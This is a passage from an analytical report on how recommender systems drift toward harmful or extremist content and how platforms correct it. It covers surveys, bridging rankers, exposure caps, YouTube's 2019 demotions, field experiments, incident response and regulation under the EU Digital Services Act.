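Surveys provide very little data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those prompts get a click. That is fewer than 100 answers per million views. To keep the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time from outweighing these answers, Kuaishou trains a small separate set of parameters on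 the answers and uses those parameters to adjust the main ranker.

Li and colleagues report that this improved satisfaction in live tests, and the company has adopted it. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) adds a correction for bias in satisfaction labels. In seven-day tests on a short-video platform, the correction raised watch time, likes, comments and a measure of retention. These all measure behaviour, so the tests can't show whether people felt better about what they watched or whether they saw less hateful content.

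Kuaishou's prompt also appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. A viewer who leaves a hateful clip in disgust after two seconds is never asked, while a fan who watches to the end may answer "satisfied". It is also hard to predict how people who weren't asked would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation.

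Explicit negative feedback is less ambiguous but rare. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of Kuaishou data from 2022. Only 29% of the sampled users flagged any video as unwanted, and over 95% of those users flagged fewer than one video in 100. The flagged videos had much the same pattern of watch time as the others, so a ranker trained on watch time would hardly distinguish them. About 8% of the users who gave negative feedback later got a video they had already flagged, which a platform could prevent without machine learning.

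### Rewarding approval across opposing groups

Bridging means favouring posts that people on opposing sides value. Suppose 30% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing users approve of one post, while 12% of each group approve of another. The first post has the higher average, 16% to 12%. A bridging ranker might instead score each post by its lower approval rate, so the second would rank higher, 12% to 2%.

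A 2020 internal Facebook study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that comments which drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality, though this was a correlation. The largest field trial so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants in the analysis had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives.

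On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between party supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. With ten main outcomes, one result significant at the 5% level could be due to chance, but the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and two similar experiments had found shifts of about 1 and 2 points.

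The trial gives only weak support for bridging itself. One ranker replaced political posts with posts that a language model rated as valuable to both average Republicans and average Democrats. It had no significant effect on hostility between the parties, and people spent less time on X. Moving constructive posts up had no significant effect either, unless the ranker also moved insults and outrage down. That combination reduced the index by 0.042, and adding posts from reliable news outlets reduced it by 0.044.

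Across all five rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers found no significant change in support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to extremism. They could alter only desktop feeds, and too few people saw the changes to give creators a reason to adapt, so a platform-wide change might have larger effects.

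Bridging can also promote the wrong posts. Antisemitic conspiracy theories circulate on both the far left and the far right, so a ranker that scored posts by agreement between those two groups could promote these theories. A post defending a minority that most people on both sides dislike might rank low. The outcome depends on which groups the platform chooses to bridge.

### Capping harmful exposure

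Instead of choosing a penalty by judgement, a team can decide how much harmful exposure it will tolerate and calculate the penalty from that:

maximise the total value of what people see

subject to: average harmful share ≤ c

and: average harmful share among the most exposed 1% ≤ d

"Value" here can be predicted engagement, survey satisfaction or a mixture. With only the cap on the average, the ranker sorts posts by

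adjusted score = v(u,i) − λ · h(i)

where v is the value of item i to user u, h is the probability that the item is harmful, and λ is the penalty multiplier. In Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022), in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*, the multiplier is the boost that protected items need in order to meet a minimum quota. With a cap on harm it works as a deduction. If the feed already meets the cap, λ is zero and the ranking doesn't change.

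Suppose a viewer values one clip at 0.40 and another at 0.33, and the first has a 30% chance of being harmful while the second has a 2% chance. The safer clip ranks higher once λ exceeds 0.25. For an enthusiast who values the first clip at 0.90, λ would have to exceed about 2. A λ just large enough to bring the average under the cap may therefore leave enthusiasts' feeds almost unchanged.

The cap on the most exposed 1% deals with this. In the earlier example, their harmful share tripled to 6% while the platform's average stayed at 0.10%. A 0.1% cap on the average would have allowed that increase, but a 3% cap on the most exposed group would not have. If μ is the multiplier for the cap on the most exposed group, the penalty is λ for most people and λ + 100μ for people in that group, because each of them counts 100 times as much in the group's average as in the platform's.

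Researchers have tried similar limits in related settings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a recommender that maximised positive feedback while limiting users' cumulative exposure to health risks. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same work as a change to YouTube's recommender to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the most exposed 5%. In an advertising test reported in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), limiting risk lowered average rewards but improved the worst cases, as expected.

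A fixed multiplier, like the fixed demotion described earlier, can become too weak. *Multi-channel Integrated Recommendation with Exposure Constraints* (2023) updates its multipliers after every request to keep each channel's exposure within limits. For harmful content, a similar rule would be

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured harmful share − c))

where η sets the size of each step. The rule is only as good as the classifier behind it. Harmful clips that the classifier misses carry little or no penalty, so they take some of the places that the penalised clips lose.

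De Toni and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee instead. They choose a cut-off score using a separate set of users, so that the expected share of unwanted videos stays below a limit α, and fill any gaps with videos the person has watched before without flagging them. The cut-off has to satisfy

(n / (n + 1)) · R̂ + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of users in that set and R̂ is the average share of their recommendations that they flagged. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 users, even if none of them flagged anything. The guarantee holds on average and not for each person. It also assumes that new users and recommendations resemble those in the set, so the team would have to recalculate the cut-off after each retraining.

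### Why a penalty or a fix may stop working

A penalty for harm can have no effect at all if the team assumes that people's tastes are fixed. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a team partly from Meta, prove this for a platform that never recommends harmful items itself. In their model, a user who rejects the recommendations chooses something from the whole internet, which may be harmful:

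chance of harm = (1 − chance of a click) × harmful share of the user's own choices

If the harmful share of those choices never changes, the only way to reduce harm is to get more clicks. The best policy then maximises clicks, however large the penalty.

Now suppose the recommendations affect tastes. Angry political clips get a click 80% of the time but raise the harmful share of the user's own choices to 10%. The user makes their own choice the other 20% of the time, so the chance of harm is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. Milder clips get a click 75% of the time and keep the harmful share at 4%, so the chance of harm is 1%. If harm counts ten times as much as a click, the milder clips score 0.65 and the angry clips 0.60. Chee and colleagues developed a method that accounts for these changes in taste, and it did up to 77% better than the alternatives in simulations based on film ratings. A platform would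 first have to estimate how its recommendations change tastes, which is much harder than predicting clicks.

A one-time correction to the data can also fade because later retrainings keep amplifying harmful content. If a team halves the harmful share by cleaning the log once, but each retraining still multiplies the odds by 1.1, as in the earlier threshold model, the share returns to its original level after about seven retrainings.

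Most studies of corrections can't detect effects that appear only when the model is updated. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested corrections offline without updating the model. They screened 347 papers and kept 24, two of which weren't about recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations. Thirteen measured only performance, such as clicks, so they couldn't show whether the correction had made the system fairer. The applications included music, advertising and an app store, but not extremist content.

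One of the 24, the simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, shows that a correction can appear to work while the problem grows. It modelled "people you may know" suggestions among 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. Majority members started with 30% more connections on average than minority members, and after 2,500 steps they had 60% more. When the researchers required equal exposure for both groups, the majority received 66% of the exposure, close to its share of members. The gap in connections still grew, though more slowly, because majority members asked for suggestions more often and were more likely to connect.

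Exposure to extremist clips could keep growing in a similar way through followed accounts, even if a platform limits the clips' share of recommendations.

### Whose values, and who can game them

Every alternative to engagement ranking imposes someone's idea of what people should see, and so does engagement ranking itself. When Facebook gave a long comment 30 times the weight of a like, its staff were making that kind of decision. Critics can still object to the alternatives on this ground, and Stray and colleagues accept a version of the objection in their 2022 survey. They argue that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids "bad" without defining "good", and that values such as free expression and safety conflict.

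More seriously, a company may disguise its judgement as the users' own. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different survey wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company could reduce this suspicion by publishing the question, its reasons for choosing it and the kinds of post it demotes because of the answers.

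People can game any target once they know about it. If a language model rewards a conciliatory tone, someone can phrase a conspiracy theory politely. Engagement is already easy to game. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages for groups such as Christians and African Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

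Random surveys are harder to manipulate because nobody can volunteer to answer, but the results still depend on what the platform samples. On the invented platform, the enthusiasts would get about a third of the questions if the platform sampled views of extremist clips, but only 1% if it sampled users. The platform should also keep at least one measure of harm, such as expert labels on a random sample of views, out of the ranker's training. Otherwise, training could improve the ranker's score on that measure while harmful exposure continued to rise.

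## Corrections to what is retrieved, ranked and shown

A team can reduce the reach of harmful content within minutes by changing which items the recommender may retrieve, how it orders them and how many items of one kind it shows. These changes work before the ranker is retrained, whereas cleaning a log doesn't affect users until engineers have retrained it.

### Rules that act on a running ranker

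The strictest measure short of removal is to make an item ineligible for recommendation. The recommender stops offering it to strangers, but followers can still find it on the author's page. In a filing with California for late 2025, TikTok describes eligibility standards meant to keep its "For You" feed suitable for a broad audience. TikTok also keeps anything posted by someone under 16 out of the feed. Mostly fans see and react to a video while it is ineligible, so the ranker may overrate it if moderators restore its eligibility on appeal.

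Demotion lowers an item's score but still allows it to be shown, so its effect depends on the scores of the other items. Suppose the last place in two people's feeds goes to an item that scores 0.35. Halving a clip's score takes it from 0.5 to 0.25 for an occasional viewer, who no longer sees it, and from 0.9 to 0.45 for an enthusiast, who still does. Halving a negative score raises it, and scores on X can be negative. Ben's score of −0.35 for the video about immigrants would rise to about −0.18, so a team has to subtract from negative scores instead.

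A cap limits how many similar items appear close together. If the recommender can show only two clips on a theme in every 20, that theme can fill at most 10% of a feed, however strongly a retrained ranker favours it. TikTok announced such a rule in 2024. According to BTW Media's *TikTok updates its eligibility standards*, the company interrupts repetitive patterns of content that is acceptable occasionally but a problem in clusters. Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page* (2024) lists subjects including dieting, extreme fitness and sadness, but not extremism. In 2026, the European Commission found in a preliminary assessment that TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which casts doubt on how well the rule has worked.

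Diversity rules penalise similarity instead of counting items. A common version fills the feed one place at a time, using

adjusted score = v(i) − θ · (greatest similarity between item i and any item already chosen)

where v(i) is the item's original score and θ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an extremist clip is already in the list and θ is 0.3. A second clip much like it has a score of 0.48 and a similarity of 0.9, so its adjusted score is 0.21. A cooking clip with a score of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.27 and takes the place.

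A diversity rule doesn't need anyone to label clips as harmful, so it can break up a run of videos whose slang no classifier recognises yet. YouTube (2019) widened its range of topics after people complained of getting endless cookie videos when they had watched one snickerdoodle recipe. But the rule could also introduce an extremist clip into a feed that had none, because it penalises unfamiliar subjects very little.

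Platforms can also limit recommendations of fast-spreading posts until someone has reviewed them. TikTok's *Content violations and bans* explains that the company may review a video at upload, when it gains popularity or when someone reports it. Suppose a post joins the review queue at 10,000 views, its views double every hour, and the review takes four hours. The post will end up with 160,000 views, or little more than 10,000 if the platform stops recommending it during the review. But if only one in 50 such posts is harmful, the platform holds back 49 harmless posts for each harmful one, and footage of a flood may lose most of its value in four hours. As a compromise, the platform could allow 5,000 recommended views an hour during the review, for a total of about 30,000.

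Rollback restores the previous ranker, so the team has to keep that version ready to run. It doesn't undo changes to people's viewing histories or the accounts they follow.

### YouTube's reduction of borderline recommendations in 2019

The change that YouTube announced in January 2019 covered borderline videos and harmful misinformation, such as claims that the earth is flat. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that American views of this content from recommendations had fallen by over half. YouTube later reported a 70% drop in watch time, after more than 30 changes to the system. The later figure covers only American viewers and recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to, and it compares four weeks in September and October with January.

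YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* describes how the company identified the videos. Outside evaluators followed public guidelines, with doctors judging medical claims, and each video received up to nine opinions. Engineers then trained models on the evaluators' consensus and used the models to assess hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. If YouTube also used those models to measure the fall, any video they failed to identify was neither demoted nor counted.

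Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked the claim from outside YouTube. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the 20 recommendations that followed the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They used no login or viewing history. Their classifier estimated whether a recommended video promoted a conspiracy theory from its title, description, transcript and comments. On videos they had labelled by hand, the classifier flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

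The conspiratorial share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019. This broadly supports YouTube's account, but the company's January baseline came soon after the peak, so part of the fall may have been the end of a temporary surge.

Faddoul and colleagues also gave more weight to recommendations shown beside videos with more views. By this measure, the share of conspiratorial recommendations rose steadily again after May 2019, and by the end of the study it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change. Ten channels went from supplying over 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations to less than 0.5%, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the channels that rose mixed conspiracy theories with legitimate videos.

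The researchers suggest that creators may have learned to evade the rules, or that YouTube may have replaced manual checks with automated ones or relaxed its criteria. They also found no recommendations of conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although the site had many, so YouTube could evidently suppress a subject when it chose to.

Many of the videos were about aliens, ancient history or prophecy, so the study is only indirect evidence about extremism. It also can't show whether personalised recommendations changed at the same pace.

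### What platforms do now

YouTube says it has applied the reduction in every market since March 2021. It aims to keep borderline content below 0.5% of views that come from recommendations of channels people don't subscribe to. Because this figure is an average, a few users could still see a lot of borderline content.

According to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025), the company withdrew fourteen of its guidelines on what it demotes in July 2025, including those for suspiciously viral posts and for repeat violators. The strength of a demotion may still depend on how often the poster has broken the rules, and on how confident Meta is in its judgement, according to its *Types of Content We Demote* (2025). In 2026 Meta began to deploy more advanced AI systems that it expects to enforce its rules more accurately.

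TikTok combines its eligibility standards with penalties for accounts. Under the 2024 rules, people who repeatedly broke the guidelines temporarily lost their place in the "For You" feed and became harder to find through search. These details may have changed, because TikTok scheduled new guidelines for 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), which tracks changes to the text.

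### Replacing links between harmful videos

All of these rules treat items one at a time or by theme. Fabbri and colleagues instead change the links between items. In their graph, each video is a node, and each recommendation shown beside a video is a link from it to the recommended one. They look for the links whose replacement would most reduce the largest expected number of steps from any harmful video to a harmless one.

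In the earlier example, where video A led to B 90% of the time and B led to A 50% of the time, the scores were 3.5 for A and 2.7 for B. Replacing the link from A to B with a link to a harmless video cuts the scores to 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Replacing the link from B to A instead cuts them to 1.9 for A and 1 for B. The first replacement is better because the worst remaining score is 1.5 rather than 1.9.

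For a larger graph, the reduction in harmful video h's score from replacing the link between u and v is

reduction = f_hu · z_v / (1/p + f_vu)

Here p is the chance that a viewer at u follows the link, z_v is the expected number of steps to escape from v, and f_hu is the expected number of visits to u by a viewer who starts at h. f_vu is the same number for a viewer who starts at v. The most useful links to replace are therefore on videos that viewers visit often, and lead to videos from which escape takes many steps.

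The new link takes the old one's position and goes to the most relevant harmless video not already in the list. Each list must keep a minimum share of its original relevance, 90% in the main tests, and higher positions count for more. In a list of five equally relevant videos, replacing the first with one half as relevant would cut the list's score to 86%, below the limit, while replacing the fifth would leave it at 92%. The limit therefore favours changes lower in the list, where fewer people click.

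Finding the best combination of swaps is computationally intractable in general, so the method makes the best single swap, updates all the scores and repeats. Fabbri and colleagues tested it on graphs built from YouTube data, with up to 105,000 videos. With five recommendations per video, ten swaps cut the worst score by over 40%. With ten recommendations per video, up to 50 swaps cut it by nearly 80%. On graphs of news articles, where unreliable articles counted as harmful, 20 swaps cut the worst score by at least 60%.

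A few swaps among hundreds of thousands of links can have this effect because the worst score often depends on a few bottlenecks. But with ten recommendations per video, the worst score started at about 719 steps, so an 80% cut still leaves about 144, far more than anyone would watch in an evening. The study also counted as harmful both alt-right channels and those from the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of commentators critical of progressive politics. Many people would dispute calling the second group harmful.

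No viewers took part in the test, and someone who wants extremist videos might ignore the harmless replacement. The method also assumes fixed recommendation lists, but most platforms now generate them for each request. A team could still use the calculation to find clusters of videos that are hard to leave, then require at least one relevant harmless video near the top of any list shown beside a video in those clusters.

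### Re-ranking X from the browser

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether moving posts in a feed changes how people feel. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could re-order their "For You" feed on X before it appeared. X did not have to cooperate or retrain anything.

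A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds before the change. After three days of normal feeds, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds for a week and added extra ones to others' feeds. Each treatment had its own control group.

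Moving hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91% and made their feelings towards the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23% and made feelings 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American polarization. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. These emotional effects were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

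The researchers found no significant change in engagement. But participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Those differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of that size, which would matter to a company.

All participants used X on a computer and saw a lot of political content, and the changes lasted only a week. The experiment is good evidence that re-ranking alone can affect hostility between ordinary partisans, but it doesn't show that demotion makes anyone less likely to join an extremist group.

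### What users can change for themselves

Someone who has lost interest in extremist videos may want to stop seeing them. *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a 2026 study from Northeastern University, tested skipping unwanted videos and marking them "Not Interested" on TikTok's mobile app. It covered cooking, fitness and sports betting rather than extremism.

The researchers developed a way to clone an account so that several test accounts would have the same history. They recorded the app's messages about what one account had watched, rewrote them as if they came from new accounts, and sent them to TikTok. In a check with cooking videos, the clones' next 200 recommendations included about as many cooking videos as the original's, and far more than those of accounts with no history. The researchers could then compare what happened when the clones behaved differently.

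In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", which is close to the share for an account with no history. The accounts that used the button had watched each cooking video before marking it, so the button outweighed the effect of watching.

Fifteen further runs, five per topic, had more mixed results. In ten of them, "Not Interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and began to watch the topic again. The study counts a relapse when such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept objecting.

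| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Most people would want a feed to bring back recipes when they start watching them again. But if a feed responds the same way to extremist videos, one bad evening could undo weeks of effort by someone trying to leave an extremist movement. A platform could instead let users block a subject for three months, regardless of what they watch in that time. TikTok may handle extremist videos differently from the three topics in the study, so the study's rates can't be applied directly to them.

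TikTok also puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many people may never find it. Such controls can't replace demotion, because committed fans have no reason to use them.

### From alarm to repair

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for choosing a response when a deployed model starts to fail. The system retrains the model only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, enough recent data have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

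A retrained model then has to pass a two-stage trial. It serves 20% of traffic, then all of it, while the system keeps the old model available. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse or the incoming data look corrupt. After a rollback for corrupt data, it blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a time limit expires.

The results don't support using these rules everywhere. Sadeghian and colleagues tested them on 13 data streams, on subjects such as weather, flights and electricity. When a retraining counted for no more than one wrong prediction, policies that simply retrained often did better, and dropping the trial stage improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. When retraining counted for more, the full rules beat three simpler policies on four streams.

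None of the streams came from a recommender, and every wrong prediction counted equally. Showing violent propaganda to a 15-year-old is a worse mistake than showing her a dull recipe, which strengthens the case for a trial. But a recommender's trial has to measure harmful exposure as well as accuracy, because a new ranker could predict engagement better than the old one while doubling the share of recommendations that are harmful.

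With that change, the framework suggests a sequence of steps for a platform team. Suppose the harmful share for the most exposed users rises from 2% to 4%, setting off an alarm.

1. Contain. The team pauses retraining and new releases, caps the affected theme and holds fast-rising posts on it for review. These limits expire after two days unless someone renews them.
2. Confirm. Reviewers label about 1,140 views from before the rise and as many from after it, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 2%. They should use views from before the containment began, because the cap itself lowers the harmful share.
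3. Roll back or demote, depending on the cause.
4. Repair the data. Engineers delete fake reactions and exclude or down-weight records from the faulty period.
5. Verify. The team tests the repaired ranker on a small random group, lifts the temporary limits in stages, and measures the harmful share again after several retrainings.

The third step depends on what the team finds.

| Cause | Response | What remains |
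|---|---|---|
| The new ranker places harmful items higher | Restore the previous ranker | Follows and viewing histories from the faulty period |
| A surge of harmful uploads | Demote or cap the theme | Views from searches and outside links |
| Demotion has stopped working, as at Facebook in 2021–22 | Make the marked items ineligible until engineers fix it | Harmful items that nobody has marked |
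| Fake accounts | Suspend them and keep retraining on hold | Their reactions, until engineers delete them |
| Reviewers or the judge changed | Lift the limits | Past figures that need correcting |

A rollback would do little about the surge of uploads, because the old ranker would choose from the same videos. If the team can't find the cause quickly, rolling back the latest release is still a reasonable gamble, provided the old version has no known faults.

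### Wrongful suppression and migration

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 9,990 harmless uploads along with 900 harmful ones. If each upload would otherwise get 100 views and demotion halves that, the harmless uploads lose about 500,000 views in total and the harmful ones lose 45,000. Losing 50 views hardly matters to someone who posts holiday videos, but a reporter who covers neo-Nazi groups may have most of her work flagged and lose half the views on it.

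Counter-speech can also be demoted by mistake. Faddoul and colleagues' classifier sometimes mistook videos that debunked conspiracy theories for videos that promoted them. TikTok's *Community Guidelines* of December 2020 allowed exceptions to removal for counter-speech, documentaries and newsworthy material. Demotion needs similar exceptions, and creators need to know about a demotion before they can appeal. A team should also label a random sample of demoted items every week and track the reach of news and counter-speech separately in each language.

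Favouring established sources reduces some of these errors but creates others. In 2019 YouTube gave more prominence to channels it considered authoritative, and viewing of its authoritative news partners grew by 60% that year. A small local outlet may report accurately but lack the standing to benefit. Faddoul and colleagues suspected that some large channels could get increasingly borderline videos recommended because YouTube trusted them.

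Limits may also drive enthusiasts to other platforms. Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts each watch 50 extremist clips a month, 50,000 in total, and a cap reduces this to ten each. If 100 of them instead move to a site with fewer rules and watch 300 each, the total falls only to 39,000, and the first platform can no longer observe 30,000 of those views. If they watch 500 each, the total rises to 59,000, which is more than before the cap.

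A platform can test whether a cap makes more people leave by applying it to a random group first, but it can't tell from its own logs where they went. The studies of demotion and re-ranking described here did not track people on other sites either. Migration is a weaker objection to limits on what strangers see, since most of them never asked for extremist clips and have little reason to look for them elsewhere.

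## Who can order a correction: company incentives and legal duties

A team that finds harmful drift can't always pause retraining, limit recommendations on a theme or restore the old ranker on its own. At a large company, it may first need agreement from people whose job is to increase viewing.

### Why a known problem may stay in place

Suppose a safety team wants to launch a cap that would cut the harmful share for the most exposed 1% of users from 6% to 3% and reduce total watch time by 0.2%. The safety team is responsible for the harmful share, and the growth team for watch time. If the growth team has to approve the launch, it can refuse even if everyone accepts the measurements.

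Matt Motyl, the former Meta researcher, told the BBC that Instagram's safety staff needed the consent of the teams in charge of Reels to launch a safety feature, and that those teams had a reason to refuse because toxic material drew more engagement. At TikTok, Ruofan Ding compared the division of work to a car company in which one team builds the engine and trusts another to build the brakes. He said TikTok tried to improve its algorithm almost weekly, and that he began to see more borderline posts. By his account, these appeared only after someone had browsed for a while, so a short test might miss them.

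Quarterly targets make some corrections look worse than they are. When YouTube started scoring tabloid-style videos lower, watch time fell at first but then recovered. If a team launched a similar change three weeks before the end of a quarter, that quarter's results would include the loss but not the recovery.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, said his team had been reducing borderline content until Meta began losing ground to TikTok. He said a senior vice-president then decided to stop limiting such content where users were engaging with it. Tim linked the decision to the share price and to a search for another "2%, 3% revenue for the next quarter".

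Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, concludes from the BBC's reporting in *Do not prioritize profit over the health of TikTok and Instagram users* (2026) that both companies deliberately prioritise extreme content. Tim's account is narrower: he described lifting a demotion, which restores the score a post would have had from predicted engagement. Prioritising the post would add a bonus to that score. Lifting a demotion can still matter a great deal. In the earlier threshold model, it would raise the monthly growth factor from 0.99 to 1.1. The BBC gave no figure for how much more borderline content people saw.

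Another former senior employee said that Meta invested in 700 staff to grow Reels but refused its safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. The 700 presumably included everyone needed to build a product, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But Meta could easily afford 12 more salaries, so a lack of money hardly explains the refusal.

Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims and said it had strict policies and had invested significantly in safety over the past decade. TikTok called the claims fabricated. Motyl gave the BBC dozens of internal documents, but the accounts of why managers made these decisions come mostly from memory, and some of the sources are anonymous.

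A company can also delay a correction by testing it for too long. Martin reports that, according to an internal TikTok review, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. A control group is the best way to find out whether a safety feature works, but TikTok could use a smaller one, since even 1% of its users would be millions of people. It could also set a date for giving everyone the feature if it works.

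### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. It loosened its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender, and brought more political posts back into people's feeds. It also said it would drop most demotions of posts that its systems only suspected of breaking the rules. Meta would focus automated scanning on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, and rely on user reports for the rest.

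These changes should affect some kinds of extremist content more than others. Meta still searches for terrorist propaganda, but a post that calls immigrants filth may now be allowed, or may stay up until someone reports it, which people who agree with it rarely do.

The effects of Meta's January 2025 changes are largely unknown. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by about half. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta has since said that the prevalence of hateful conduct has stayed consistent. But that figure excludes posts that Meta now allows, however many people see them, so a fair comparison would apply the old rules to views from before and after January 2025.

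The changes also vary by country. In March 2026, Meta's UK policy director told a parliamentary committee that fact-checking was still running in Britain, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026).

### The EU's Digital Services Act and TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the serious risks their services create, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights, and people's mental and physical well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommenders' design affects each risk. Article 35 requires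 reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and changing the recommender.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had breached both articles. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers repeated exposure to videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, but not extremism. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender could draw people into long runs of such videos, and that its safeguards were not reasonable, proportionate and effective.

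TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people direct and intuitive control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue.

Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Officials told journalists, including Martin, that they deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They said TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed don't work, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. As a result, outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence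 is.

Isola examined TikTok's own risk assessment for 2025, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing can harm people even when each video is within the rules. TikTok put this risk in a broad category with extended use and social comparison, and rated the whole category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, so a reader can't tell how it rated repeated exposure. TikTok also doesn't state in the assessment how much repetition it tolerates.

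To justify the lower rating, TikTok cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these figures can't show whether the safeguard against repetition works, because the safeguard acts on videos that TikTok doesn't remove. TikTok could remove twice as many videos and still show someone 50 permitted ones in a row.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want and to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. These changes could help someone who lingers on sad videos without wanting more of them. They would do less to reduce extremist content in the feeds of people who want it, since those people would say so. The Commission also wants regular tests of the algorithm, which could reveal any kind of harmful drift if they covered the right subjects.

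Enforcement is too slow to serve as an early warning. The Commission had opened its investigation more than two years before, and in that time the harmful share in the earlier threshold model would grow about tenfold.

### Duties in the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to have effective systems to protect all users from illegal content. *Crisis response protocol*, published by the regulator Ofcom, explains that services children are likely to use must also protect them from content harmful to children. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend ways to meet these duties. According to the UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, a company that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied. It can choose other measures if it can show that they meet the duties equally well.

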